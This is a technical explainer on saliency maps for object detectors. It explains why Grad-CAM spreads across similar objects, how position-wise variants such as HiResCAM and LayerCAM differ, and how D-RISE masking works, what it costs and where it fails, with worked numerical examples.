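# Saliency maps for object detectors: D-RISE, G-CAME, ODSmoothGrad and how they differ from classifier activation maps

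## What a detector outputs and what a saliency map should explain

An object detector is a computer vision model that takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a label such as "dog" or "bicycle" and a confidence score. Driver-assistance systems use detectors to find pedestrians, and medical researchers use them to locate tumours in scans. Nearly all current detectors are deep neural networks that compute boxes using millions of learned weights, and the output doesn't show why a given box is there. A saliency map is one attempt to explain a single output of the model, using a heat map over the image that scores how much each region mattered to that output.

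Researchers first developed saliency maps for image classifiers. A classifier returns one list of class scores for the whole image and no positions, so there is little doubt that a map should show which pixels raised the score of a chosen class. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) made such a map for a photograph of several sheep in which the classifier ResNet-50 had also predicted a cow. The map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep.

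A detector produces many outputs for one image. *ODSmoothGrad* (Gwon and Howell, 2023) illustrates how this differs from classification with a photograph of two Labrador retrievers. A classifier gives the photograph a single Labrador score, so there is a single map. The detector Faster R-CNN draws a box around each dog, and each box can have its own map. A class-specific map highlights evidence for a category anywhere in the image, while an instance-specific map highlights evidence for one detected object. Explaining why a detector drew a particular box requires an instance-specific map.

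### From image to boxes

*Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) describes a detector that is still used in saliency experiments. Its convolutional network slides small learned filters over the image to produce a stack of feature maps. These are grids much coarser than the image, and each cell records how strongly some learned visual pattern is present near that spot. An image of 1000 × 600 pixels becomes a grid of roughly 60 × 40 cells. The numbers the detector computes at one grid position depend on a patch much wider than the cell, 171 or 228 pixels across in the two networks that Ren and colleagues tried, so pixels well outside a small object can affect its box.

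At each grid position, the detector places nine reference boxes, called anchors, in three sizes and three shapes, for a total of about 20,000 across the image. For each anchor, the network estimates the probability that it holds an object of any class, called the objectness score, and computes four corrections that shift and resize the anchor to fit the object. The corrected boxes are the proposals.

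Many proposals cover the same object, and the detector needs a way to recognise duplicates. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area that two boxes share / area that they cover together

Intersection over union (IoU) runs from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes. Two squares of 100 × 100 pixels, one shifted 10 pixels to the side, share 9,000 pixels and together cover 11,000, so their IoU is 0.82. A 20-pixel shift lowers it to 0.67. Researchers also use IoU to measure how well a detector's box fits the box that a human annotator drew.

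Non-maximum suppression uses IoU to remove the duplicates. It keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every other box whose IoU with it exceeds a set limit, and repeats this with the highest-scoring box that remains until it has processed them all. It can also delete a correct box when two real objects stand close together. Ren and colleagues set the limit at 0.7, which left about 2,000 proposals per image, and at test time they kept at most the best 300.

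The second stage of the detector then uses the part of the feature maps under each surviving proposal to compute a score for every class and a refined box. A confidence threshold discards the boxes with low scores, and another round of non-maximum suppression removes the remaining duplicates, leaving the final output.

Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, the paper that introduced the method D-RISE, write each candidate box as one row of numbers:

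d = (x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, O, p₁, …, p_C)

The first four numbers are the coordinates of two opposite corners, O is the objectness score, and p₁ to p_C are the scores for the C classes. The detector YOLOv3 has 85 numbers per box when used with the 80 classes of COCO, a standard dataset of annotated everyday photographs. Some detectors do not output O. Faster R-CNN, for example, computes objectness for its proposals but does not attach it to its final boxes.

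Faster R-CNN is a two-stage detector because it proposes boxes and then classifies them. One-stage detectors predict boxes and class scores together, without a separate proposal stage. The original YOLO, which Redmon, Divvala and colleagues (2015) presented in *You Only Look Once*, divides the image into a 7 × 7 grid and predicts two boxes per cell, 98 in all, in a single pass. Transformer detectors are built from attention layers, which let every part of the input influence every other part. This line of detectors began with DETR, which Carion, Massa and colleagues (2020) introduced in *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers*. DETR starts with a fixed set of learned vectors, called object queries, and turns each into either a labelled box or "no object". On COCO it makes 100 such predictions per image, according to the review *Object Detection with Transformers* (2023), while the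 average COCO image holds about seven objects. Training matches each real object to exactly one prediction, so the network learns to avoid duplicates and needs no non-maximum suppression.

These families affect the choice of explanation method, since some methods work only on one-stage or only on two-stage models (Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad, 2025, *Explaining What Machines See*). Most of the saliency studies that follow concern convolutional detectors with the suppression step described above. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that most convolutional detectors still depend on this step, non-maximum suppression. YOLO26 itself can run with or without it. One output branch produces 8,400 candidates, each with four box numbers and a score per class but no objectness, and leaves the duplicates to non-maximum suppression. The default branch skips that step and returns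 at most 300 detections. Transformer detectors used to be too slow for live video but have since caught up. *RF-DETR* (Robinson, Robicheaux and colleagues, 2025) reported the first real-time detector to pass 60 on COCO's average precision, a score out of 100 that rewards a detector for finding the objects and placing its boxes tightly.

In YOLOv3, the confidence threshold and non-maximum suppression delete boxes without changing the scores or coordinates of the boxes that remain. A saliency map for a remaining box therefore explains that box's scores and coordinates, but not why its near-duplicates were removed. In DETR, attention layers suppress duplicates inside the network, so the score of one prediction can depend on the others. A map for that score may partly reflect why this query, rather than another, detected the object.

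### Choosing the target

A saliency method explains a single number by measuring how it changes when the pixels change, so someone must first choose the number. For a classifier, this means choosing a class, while for a detector it means choosing one entry, or some combination of entries, from a row like the one above. The target is the detection, or the single number within it, that the map has to explain.

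Suppose a detector has drawn a box around a cat. A saliency map can explain the class score by showing which pixels led the detector to label the object a cat. The D-RISE maps of Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that the face matters more than the body for this label. A map can also explain the position of one edge of the box, such as the right one. The important pixels could then be quite different. If the tail sticks out to the right, its tip may determine where the edge falls while contributing almost nothing to the label. Gwon and Howell compute five maps for every detection, one for the class score and one for each of the four edges. They argue that the edge maps are most useful when the predicted box has shifted away from the annotated one. An engineer could not explain that shift from a class-score map alone.

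Class scores and box coordinates also differ in what an increase means. A higher class score means more confidence, so pixels can support it or count against it. A larger x-coordinate only means that the edge lies further to the right. Pixels can shift the predicted edge left or right, but neither direction obviously counts as evidence for the edge.

The third option is to explain the detection as a whole, which requires combining the box, label and objectness into one number. D-RISE compares the original detection with the boxes that the detector returns for an altered image. It multiplies the IoU of the boxes, the similarity of their class scores and the objectness of the new box, so the product is low if any of the three is low. This suits a user who wants to know what the detection as a whole depended on, but not one who wants to know whether a region mattered to the label or to the position,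 because the product falls in either case.

A detection score can reflect a box's position as well as its class. In the 2015 YOLO, the confidence attached to a box estimates the probability that an object is there multiplied by the IoU between the predicted box and the true one. The detector multiplies this confidence by the class probability before applying its threshold. A saliency map for the resulting score therefore explains a different number from a map for the class probability alone, though both could be captioned "why the model detected a dog". The two maps may disagree about the same box and both be right.

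### Making and measuring maps

There are three main ways to make a saliency map. Masking methods such as D-RISE hide random parts of the image, run the model on each altered copy, and give high values to regions that tend to be visible when the target is high. Gradient methods such as ODSmoothGrad compute the derivative of the target with respect to each pixel, which is the rate at which the target changes as that pixel changes. Class activation maps (CAMs) add up the network's internal feature maps, each weighted by its importance to a score, and enlarge the sum to the size of the image. Grad-CAM is the best-known version for classifiers, and *G-CAME* (2023) adapts the idea to detectors.

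Later sections quote four measures of how good a map is. Two of them are localisation scores, which compare the map with a box or outline that a human annotator drew around the object. The pointing game comes from *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016). It takes the single highest point of each map and counts a hit if that point lies on an annotated object of the right category, and a miss otherwise:

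pointing game = hits / (hits + misses)

The usual practice is to compute this for each category and then average. The energy-based pointing game, from *Score-CAM* (2019), uses the whole map instead of its peak. In the form that Nguyen, Nguyen and Cao (2025) give in *ODExAI*, a framework for evaluating detector explanations, it is:

energy-based pointing game = sum of map values inside the object's box / sum of all map values

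Deletion and insertion ignore the annotations and go back to the model. Petsiuk and colleagues defined both for classifiers in the 2018 RISE paper:

- Deletion removes pixels from the image in the map's order of importance, most important first, and plots the model's score against the fraction removed. The result is the area under that curve, and lower is better, since removing what the model depends on should make the score collapse early.
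- Insertion starts from a blank or heavily blurred image and adds pixels back in the same order. The result is again the area under the curve, and higher is better.

Insertion and deletion tests on a detector need a score to replace the classifier's class probability. In D-RISE, Petsiuk and colleagues used their product of box, class and objectness similarity, which measures how much of the original detection remains at each step. Nguyen and colleagues also report the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve as a single "over-all" figure.

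### On the object, or on what the model used

These measures reflect two different requirements. The map should lie on the object, and it should be faithful, meaning that it marks the regions the model's output depends on. The two requirements coincide when the model relies only on the object, but training does not force a detector to do so. The network can also use context, the image content outside the object's box, and this often helps.

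The RISE paper gives the example of a car on a road. If a classifier predicts "car" partly because of the road, a faithful map has to mark the road, but doing so would lower the map's score on a metric based on the car's bounding box.

Two papers found saliency in much the same place for kitchen sinks, but one treated it as an error in the map and the other as a finding about the model. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) shows a map for the category "sink", made with the classifier GoogleNet, that highlights the tap. The paper lists this as a typical failure and attributes it to taps and sinks so often appearing together. In 2020, Petsiuk and colleagues averaged their D-RISE maps over many detected sinks in COCO and found high values above the sink, outside the box. They then realised that the annotators had not counted the tap as part of the sink, and concluded that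 the detector had learned to use the tap to find the sink.

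## Why class activation maps made for classifiers fail on detectors

Grad-CAM is fast, needs no retraining and runs on almost any convolutional network, so it was a natural method to try on detectors, but the resulting maps were poor. Papers that introduce saliency methods for detectors usually argue that classifier maps do not transfer, though some of their reasons are weak. The maps are poor mostly because Grad-CAM averages the gradient over all positions in the image.

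### How CAM and Grad-CAM work

The original class activation map (CAM) works only for classifiers with a particular ending. The last convolutional layer produces a stack of feature maps A₁, A₂ and so on, each a grid of Z cells. Global average pooling then reduces each feature map to its mean, and the network computes the score S of a class as a weighted sum of those means:

S = Σₖ wₖ × (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Aₖ(i, j)

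Here k runs over the feature maps, i and j run over the grid positions, and wₖ is the learned weight for feature map k and this class. The order of the sums does not matter, so S is also the average over all positions of Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(i, j). This inner sum is the CAM. Each cell's value in the CAM, divided by Z, is that cell's contribution to the class score.

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, replaced the learned weights with gradients, so the method no longer depends on this ending. It has four steps:

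1. Run the image through the network and take the raw score y of the chosen class, before the network converts its scores into probabilities.
2. Compute the gradient ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j) of that score with respect to every cell of every feature map in the last convolutional layer.
3. Average the gradient over all positions to get one weight per feature map: αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j).
4. Add up the feature maps using these weights and set negative results to zero: M(i, j) = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j)).

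The map M is as coarse as the feature maps, which have 14 × 14 cells for the classifier VGG. Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last convolutional layer because its features are the most meaningful ones that still have positions. They used the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, to keep only the features that raise the class score. Cells with negative values probably belong to other categories, and without the ReLU the maps sometimes highlighted more than the chosen class.

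In the networks that CAM was made for, which include common classifiers such as ResNet and GoogLeNet, the averaging in step 3 loses no information. The score depends only on the mean of each feature map, so the gradient is wₖ/Z in every cell. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) proves that CAM and Grad-CAM produce identical maps for these networks once the maps are on the same scale. In other networks the gradient can differ from cell to cell, and averaging discards the differences.

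### The argument that they do not transfer

Petsiuk and colleagues made most of the argument in the D-RISE paper, and Zhao and Chan (2023), in *ODAM*, a gradient method for detectors, added the point about averaging. Its premises are:

- A detector has many outputs, while Grad-CAM explains a single score.
- Averaging the gradient over positions discards where the object is.
- A detector also predicts box coordinates, and these need explaining too.
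- An object that the detector never found offers no obvious score to start from.

A detector's many outputs are only a small barrier to using Grad-CAM. Selvaraju and colleagues note that y can be any differentiable activation in the network, so it can be the class score of one particular box. In *Explaining YOLO*, Kirchknopf, Slijepčević and colleagues (2022) tried this on a modified Tiny YOLOv3, a small detector that they trained on road scenes. They traced a final box back through non-maximum suppression to its objectness and class probability, and computed a Grad-CAM map for each in about half a second.

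Both maps spread well beyond the box. For a correctly detected pedestrian, the class map highlighted mostly people, including others besides the detected one. The objectness map highlighted areas wherever the network detected a possible object. Computing a map from a single box's score therefore still produces a class-specific map, not an instance-specific one.

Researchers still use Grad-CAM on detectors. *A Comparative Study of YOLOv8 to YOLOv11 Performance in Underwater Vision Tasks* (2025) applied it to images of coral and fish and concluded from the coral maps that the detectors relied on features unrelated to the object. It also warns that Grad-CAM assumes a single class prediction, while YOLO produces outputs for every grid cell, and attributes a conflict between the maps and the accuracy figures to Grad-CAM's shortcomings. If the method is that unreliable on YOLO, its maps are weak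 evidence that the detectors used the wrong features.

Box coordinates are also differentiable, so Grad-CAM can target the edge of a box as easily as a label. A class-score map leaves the edges unexplained only because it targets the class score. The ReLU is harder to justify when the target is an edge. With a class score, it keeps the regions that support the label, but with the x-coordinate of a left edge, it keeps the regions that push the edge to the right, which makes the box smaller, and hides those that push it outwards. The one-stage detector FCOS encodes edges as distances from a central point, so a larger number means a larger box and the ReLU keeps the regions that expand it. Two detectors could therefore draw the same left edge but yield maps of opposite regions, only because they encode the edge differently.

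Missed objects are a more serious difficulty because a detector's final output contains nothing for them, whereas a classifier has a score for every class, including those it did not predict. Petsiuk and colleagues conclude that gradient methods have no starting point in such a case. However, the detector may have scored a proposal near the object and then discarded it. The problem also applies to every gradient method, including those that don't use activation maps.

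None of these three points explains why a map for one pedestrian lights up the others. The averaging does.

### Two people on a 4 × 4 grid

Suppose a 4 × 4 feature map responds to people. Two people stand in the same row, three cells apart, and the activation is 8 at each person's cell and 0 elsewhere. The detector draws a box around each person. The class score of the left person's box has a gradient of 0.5 at the left person's cell and 0 at the other 15 cells.

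Grad-CAM averages the gradient over all 16 cells, so the weight of the feature map is 0.5/16, or about 0.031. Multiplying every activation by this weight gives 0.25 for both the left person and the right one. The table shows the row with both people; every other cell is 0.

| | Cell 1 (left person) | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 (right person) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Gradient of the left person's score | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
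| Grad-CAM: average gradient × activation | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Gradient × activation in each cell | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Software usually rescales a map so that its highest value is 1, which makes both people equally bright, even though a small change at the right person's cell would not affect the left person's score at all. If the right person's score has a gradient of 0.5 at the right cell, its Grad-CAM map is identical to the left person's, so both detections get the same explanation.

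The same map could be correct for a classifier. A classifier might compute its score for "person" by averaging this feature map and multiplying the result by 0.5. The average activation is 16/16 = 1, so the score is 0.5, and each of the two people contributes 0.25. Grad-CAM again gives each person 0.25, which here matches their contributions.

A real network has hundreds of feature maps, so Grad-CAM can give different values to two people who look different. But it uses the same weights at every position, so it gives similar values to any two positions with similar features, whichever box it is explaining.

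YOLOv3's last layer has a separate channel for each of the 85 numbers that describe a box, repeated for each anchor, and each channel has one cell per grid position. The "person" score of one box is therefore a single cell in a single channel. When Grad-CAM targets that score at this layer, only that channel gets any weight, so the map shows the detector's "person" score at every position. Petsiuk and colleagues say this is why their Grad-CAM maps for two different people in one photograph highlighted all objects of similar categories.

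Zhao and Chan measured how much the maps spread to other objects on FCOS, using well-detected objects in COCO and the confidence score of each detection as the target. They computed what share of the heat inside object boxes fell in boxes other than the target's. The share was 77.0% for Grad-CAM and 34.8% for ODAM, which keeps a separate weight for each position. Some of this spread is unavoidable because boxes overlap. D-RISE, which explains single detections by masking, had a share of 71.0%, but the highest point of its map lay inside the target's box 82.6% of the time, against 26.7% for Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM's figure fell to 15.7% on CrowdHuman, which has about 23 people per image, as expected for a method that can't distinguish one person from another.

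### Keeping a weight for each position

The last row of the table avoids the problem by multiplying each activation by its own gradient. Two CAM variants work this way. HiResCAM, which Draelos and Carin proposed in 2020, adds the products over all feature maps and then removes negative totals. LayerCAM removes the negative gradients first:

HiResCAM: M(i, j) = ReLU(Σₖ Gₖ(i, j) × Aₖ(i, j))

LayerCAM: M(i, j) = Σₖ ReLU(Gₖ(i, j)) × Aₖ(i, j)

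Gₖ(i, j) is the gradient ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j). In the two-person example, both variants give 4 to the left person and 0 to the right one. They differ when a feature lowers the score. If a second feature map has an activation of 4 and a gradient of −0.5 at the left person's cell, HiResCAM subtracts 2 and gives 2, while LayerCAM ignores the negative gradient and still gives 4.

Both methods come from work on classifiers. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues designed *LayerCAM* to produce maps from earlier layers, whose finer grids locate objects more precisely. Draelos and Carin designed HiResCAM to show only what the classifier used. On medical scans, they found cases where Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and body wall for a lung abnormality, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs. So averaging gradients can also mislead on classifiers that do not end in global average pooling.

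It can also make a map look better. Draelos and Carin asked crowd workers to compare the two methods on 250 pairs of maps from a version of the ResNet-34 classifier. For most classes, the workers more often judged the Grad-CAM map to be larger, smoother and more focused on the object. The Grad-CAM maps also overlapped slightly better with the annotated outlines (mean IoU of 31.8% against 29.1%). Draelos and Carin explain that Grad-CAM maps tend to spread beyond the locations the model used, which often covers more of the object.

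HiResCAM has a mathematical guarantee, but only for networks that end in one fully connected layer, which computes each class score as a weighted sum of all activations. In such a network, the products that HiResCAM adds up are the terms of that sum. The guarantee is of limited help with detectors. According to *G-CAME*, most one-stage detectors predict a box from a single cell of the final feature map, so the gradient is zero at every other cell. At that layer, HiResCAM would give a correct but almost useless map with one bright cell, showing where the detector computed the score but not which parts of the image that cell depended on. A more informative map has to use an earlier layer, where the guarantee no longer holds.

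The evidence on detectors is nevertheless encouraging. In *On Thin Ice*, Zhou, Aghakishiyeva and colleagues (2025) trained Faster R-CNN to find harbour seals in drone photographs and explained its class scores with both variants. The map's highest point lay inside a labelled box in 125 of 132 cases for LayerCAM and 92 of 132 for HiResCAM. But every labelled object is a seal, so a map that highlighted the wrong seal could still count as a hit. The result therefore does not show that either method can separate two seals.

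*Spatial Sensitive Grad-CAM++* (Yamauchi, 2024) tests this more directly by comparing Grad-CAM with SSGrad-CAM on Faster R-CNN and COCO. SSGrad-CAM keeps Grad-CAM's averaged weights but also multiplies each weighted feature map by the size of the gradient at each position, scaled from 0 to 1. This raised the pointing game score with boxes from 0.389 to 0.911. Deletion improved from 0.201 to 0.071 and insertion from 0.650 to 0.916, both measured on the class probability. Since the two methods are otherwise the same, this is good evidence that missing position information caused most of Grad-CAM's failure. It also suggests that averaged weights do little harm if something else restores that information.

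Grad-CAM++, an older classifier method, also gives each feature map just one weight, a weighted average of the positive gradients, yet it beat D-RISE on all three measures in the same comparison. It scored 0.649 on the pointing game, 0.104 on deletion and 0.853 on insertion, against 0.624, 0.154 and 0.781 for D-RISE. But Yamauchi ran D-RISE with only 1,000 masks, which makes its maps noisier than the 5,000 Petsiuk and colleagues used for most of theirs. Zhao and Chan, who ran D-RISE with 5,000 masks on FCOS, found that Grad-CAM++ scored 26.6% on the pointing game, no better than Grad-CAM and far below D-RISE. A method that averages over positions can evidently do fairly well on one detector and badly on another.

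Transformer detectors offer another way to keep positions. In DETR, each object query has its own attention weights over the image grid, so every detected object gets a separate set of position weights, with no gradient needed. *EIVE* (Xiang, Li and Dai, 2026) turns these weights into one map per detection. The paper still describes extending classifier methods to detectors as challenging, because a map has to account for both the label and the location of several objects at once. It also acknowledges that, in studies of classifiers, attention weights often failed to reflect what a decision was based on, so EIVE combines the weights from several layers.

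### Grad-CAM, plain gradients and D-RISE on YOLOv3

The D-RISE paper has the most direct comparison in the early literature between classifier methods and a detector method. Petsiuk and colleagues explained every detection YOLOv3 made on the COCO 2017 validation images. They applied Grad-CAM and plain gradients to the class probability of each detection. Plain gradients are computed with respect to the pixels instead of the feature maps.

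| Method (YOLOv3, COCO, 2020) | Pointing game, boxes | Pointing game, outlines | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.5232 | 0.4209 | 0.0762 | 0.4050 |
| Plain gradients | 0.7304 | 0.5195 | 0.0464 | 0.4561 |
| D-RISE | 0.9656 | 0.8458 | 0.0440 | 0.5622 |

Grad-CAM came last on every measure. Its pointing game score of 0.52 may overstate its performance, since a class-specific map can succeed whenever the image contains only one object of the class. Plain gradients, which aren't averaged over positions, scored 0.73, which is consistent with averaging being the problem. But Petsiuk and colleagues judged that the gradient maps couldn't explain a particular detection either. Keeping the positions is apparently not enough if the map is very noisy.

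The deletion and insertion columns favour D-RISE because both tests track the combined similarity score that D-RISE explains, while the other two methods explained only the class probability. This probably does not account for D-RISE's lead over Grad-CAM, because D-RISE was still ahead when Yamauchi scored both methods on Faster R-CNN using the class probability alone, with 0.154 against 0.201 on deletion and 0.781 against 0.650 on insertion.

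D-RISE's lead over plain gradients is much less secure. The two differ widely on the pointing game and insertion, but their deletion scores are close, at 0.0440 and 0.0464. A deletion score is the similarity to the original detection, averaged over the whole run, so both averages were below 5%. YOLOv3 must have lost the object almost as soon as pixels were removed. One likely reason is that the combined similarity drops sharply if the match in box, label or objectness does, and removing scattered pixels from an object may be enough to cause that. A noisy map can then score nearly as well on deletion as one that marks the object clearly.

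## Masking the image: D-RISE and its successors

D-RISE masks random parts of the image and needs only the detector's inputs and outputs, not its gradients or feature maps. It can therefore explain both one-stage and two-stage models, as well as commercial services that keep their weights private. However, it must run the detector thousands of times for each image.

### Random masks for classifiers

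The masks come from RISE, which Petsiuk and colleagues designed for classifiers in 2018. RISE defines the importance of a pixel as the average class score over all masks that leave the pixel visible:

S(λ) = E[ f(I ⊙ M) | M(λ) = 1 ]

Here λ is the pixel, M is a random mask of zeros and ones, I ⊙ M is the image with the masked pixels turned black, and f is the model's score for the class. If the pixel matters, the score tends to be higher in the copies that show it. RISE estimates this average from a sample of masks that each hide about half the image, using 4,000 masks for the classifier VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50.

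One reason to hide half the image at once is that smaller changes can have no effect on the detector's output. In *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models*, Andres, Martinez-Seras and colleagues (2024) instead slid one small black window across pictures of a workspace that people share with a robot arm, using the detector YOLOv8. Windows of 32 and 64 pixels produced maps for the small robot gripper but none for the people, probably because YOLOv8 still recognised a person with so little hidden.

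RISE also draws each mask on a coarse grid and enlarges it, instead of masking pixels one by one. Scattered black pixels can change a network's score sharply for reasons that have little to do with the object, and there are far too many possible pixel-level masks to sample well.

### D-RISE step by step

Petsiuk and colleagues kept these masks for D-RISE and replaced the class score with a score for a whole detection. The method has seven steps:

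1. Draw a random mask on a grid of 16 × 16 cells, making each cell visible (1) or hidden (0) with equal probability.
2. Enlarge the mask to slightly more than the size of the image and cut out a piece of the right size at a random position. For an image of 640 × 640 pixels, each cell becomes 40 pixels wide and the enlarged mask 680, which leaves room for a shift of up to 40 pixels.
3. Multiply the image by the mask, run the detector on the result and collect its proposals. Repeat this for all the masks.
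4. Write the target as a row of numbers: the four coordinates of its box, an objectness of 1, and a class score of 1 for its label and 0 for every other class.
5. Compare the target t with every proposal j: s(t, j) = IoU(t, j) × cos(Pₜ, Pⱼ) × Oⱼ.
6. Take the highest of these scores as the weight w of the mask.
7. Multiply each mask by its weight and add them all up: H = Σᵢ wᵢ Mᵢ.

The enlargement in step 2 blends neighbouring cells together, so the masked image has no hard edges that could trigger a false detection. The random shift moves the borders between cells, which would otherwise fall in the same places in every mask.

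In step 5, P is the list of class scores and O is the objectness. The cosine similarity is cos(Pₜ, Pⱼ) = Pₜ·Pⱼ / (‖Pₜ‖ ‖Pⱼ‖), which is 1 when the two lists have the same proportions and 0 when no class has a nonzero score in both. D-RISE omits the last factor for detectors without an objectness output, such as Faster R-CNN.

Only steps 4 to 7 depend on the target, so one set of detector runs is enough for every detection in the image. The target can be any labelled box, including one a person has drawn around an object the detector missed.

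### Why the score is a product and the weight a maximum

Multiplying the three factors makes the score high only when all three are high, whereas an average can be high even when one factor is 0. Suppose a mask hides the target dog but leaves a second dog visible elsewhere. The second dog's box has an IoU of 0 with the target, a class similarity of 0.95 and an objectness of 0.9. The product is 0, but the average is 0.62, which would give the mask a high weight even though it hides the target.

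Andres and colleagues showed how much the score matters by explaining YOLOv8's detections in seven overhead pictures of battery parts with both RISE and D-RISE, using the same kind of masks and changing only the score. For individual batteries, of which each picture can hold several, the highest point of the map lay inside the correct box about 1% of the time with RISE and every time with D-RISE. Seven pictures are very few, but a gap this large is hard to attribute to chance.

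The product includes objectness because the cosine compares only the proportions of the class scores. A proposal with scores of 0.6 for dog and 0.2 for cat has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with a target labelled "dog", and so does a proposal with scores of 0.06 and 0.02. The second proposal is far less confident, and in YOLOv3 only the objectness would show this.

D-RISE takes the maximum score because no particular proposal belongs to the target. A detector returns many overlapping boxes, and the set changes with each masked image, so D-RISE uses the best match in each set. Adding up the scores would favor masks that leave many poor duplicates. Thirty boxes with a score of 0.1 each would outweigh one nearly perfect box.

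Taking the maximum makes the saliency map less reliable when objects overlap. Suppose two people stand close together and their boxes have an IoU of 0.4. If a mask hides the target person but not the neighbour, the detector still finds the neighbour's box, which scores perhaps 0.4 × 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.34. Pixels on the neighbour then gain importance for the target's detection.

### An example with three masks

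The table shows one detected dog under three masks. The first leaves most of the dog visible, the second hides about half of it, and the third hides all of it.

| Mask | IoU | Class similarity | Objectness | Weight | Pixel A | Pixel B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.684 | visible | hidden |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.27 | visible | visible |
| 3 | no overlapping box | – | – | 0 | hidden | visible |

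Pixel A is visible in the first two masks, so its value in the map is 0.684 + 0.27 = 0.954. Pixel B is visible in the last two and gets 0.27 + 0 = 0.27. Pixel A therefore looks about 3.5 times as important.

A third pixel, visible in all three masks, would also get 0.954, although the detector lost the dog in one of them. Dividing by the number of masks that show each pixel would give pixel A 0.477 and the third pixel 0.318. RISE corrects for how often masks show a pixel on average, but neither RISE nor D-RISE counts this separately for each pixel. With thousands of masks, every pixel is visible about equally often, so this adds only a little noise.

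### Cost and speckle

With their usual 5,000 masks, Petsiuk and colleagues needed about 70 seconds per image on an Nvidia V100 graphics card for YOLOv3 and 170 seconds for Faster R-CNN, or 14 and 34 milliseconds per masked copy. Zhao and Chan needed about three minutes per image for FCOS on a newer card.

Even 5,000 masks leave visible bright speckles scattered over the background, because the number of masks in which a pixel is visible varies by chance. This number averages about 2,500, with a standard deviation of about 35, or 1.4%. Two background pixels can therefore differ by a few per cent although neither affects the detection, and the random weights of the masks add further variation. With 500 masks, the standard deviation rises to 4.5% of the average.

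An irrelevant pixel also collects about half of the total weight, because it is visible in about half the masks. Important pixels stand out only by scoring above this baseline. This explains why a D-RISE map can peak in the right place and still have most of its heat elsewhere. In Zhao and Chan's tests on COCO, only 17.4% of the heat lay inside the target's box.

Petsiuk and colleagues also tried a finer grid of 30 × 30 cells, which shows more detail but produced more speckle with the same number of masks. A smaller cell hides less of the object, so it changes the score less, while the noise stays the same. They used the fine grid mainly for maps averaged over many detections of one class, where much of the noise cancels out. Even for these averaged maps, they had to reduce the number of masks to 2,000 for Faster R-CNN because of the computation required.

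The best grid also depends on the size of the object. In an example from Zhao and Chan, a 16 × 16 grid suited a baseball bat better than the person holding it. Andres and colleagues tested different grids on their workspace pictures. With the pictures reduced to 360 × 640 pixels, the pointing game score rose from 0.76 with a 16 × 16 grid to 0.88 with 8 × 8 and 0.92 with 4 × 4. At full resolution, the 8 × 8 grid did best. The test set had only 18 pictures, so the exact figures mean little, but they suggest that no single grid suits every image. A user who wants to explain both the bat and the person has to use one grid for both or do two sets of detector runs.

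### Small neighbours and crowds

D-RISE also has trouble separating very small objects that are close together. In a COCO photograph of 640 × 480 pixels, one cell of a 16 × 16 grid covers 40 × 30 pixels. Two birds 15 pixels apart often fall into the same cell, so most masks hide both or neither. The scores of both detections then rise and fall together, and D-RISE gives them nearly the same map even if the detector told them apart.

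Small boxes also make the weights less stable. Shifting a box sideways by 10 pixels lowers its IoU to 0.82 if the box is 100 × 100 pixels, but to 0.33 if it is 20 × 20. A slight displacement therefore removes most of a small object's score, whether or not the mask hid anything important.

The worst published result for D-RISE comes from CrowdHuman, a dataset of crowds in which "person" is the only category. Using the FCOS detector, Zhao and Chan found that the highest point of the map lay inside the target's box just 1.5% of the time. Of the heat inside people's boxes, 95.3% fell on people other than the target. In an image with 23 people of equal size, a uniform map would put about 96% of that heat on the others, so D-RISE did hardly any better at telling people apart.

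Zhao and Chan blame the class term, which carries less information when there are few categories. With only one category, it carries none, because the list of class scores has a single entry and the cosine similarity of two positive numbers is always 1. If the detector also has no objectness output, only the IoU is left, so a proposal with a confidence of 0.02 counts as much as one with 0.98 if its box is in the right place.

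The missing class term is probably not the whole explanation. The YOLOv8 software returns only the top class for each box, so Andres and colleagues had to drop the class similarity and use IoU times the confidence score. D-RISE still found every individual battery in their seven pictures. Batteries on a workbench are easier than a crowd because they don't block each other, but the result suggests that D-RISE can work without the class term if the score still includes some measure of confidence and the objects are well separated. On CrowdHuman, the overlapping boxes and the coarse grid probably caused much of the problem.

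### Masks that follow the image

Several later methods replace the grid with superpixels, which are patches of adjacent pixels with similar colours. The usual algorithm, SLIC, splits an image into a chosen number of superpixels. Their borders tend to follow the outlines of objects, so a mask can hide a whole wheel or ear and leave the surroundings untouched.

Sejr, Schneider-Kamp and Ayoub (2021), in *Surrogate Object Detection Explainer (SODEx) with YOLOv4 and LIME*, took this approach soon after D-RISE. SODEx first turns the detector into a yes-or-no classifier for one detection, which asks whether the object is still there. Any method for classifiers can then explain the answer, and the paper uses LIME, a method from 2016. LIME hides random sets of superpixels and fits a linear model to the resulting scores:

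g(z) = β₀ + Σⱼ βⱼ zⱼ

Here zⱼ is 1 if superpixel j is visible and 0 if not, and the coefficient βⱼ measures that superpixel's importance. This method is closely related to D-RISE's weighted sum. If the masks hide each region independently and the fit weights all masks equally, βⱼ approaches the average score with region j visible minus the average with it hidden, which ranks the regions in the same order as D-RISE would. The main difference is the shape of the regions. SODEx shows a few important superpixels instead of a smooth map, so any mistake in the segmentation carries over to the explanation.

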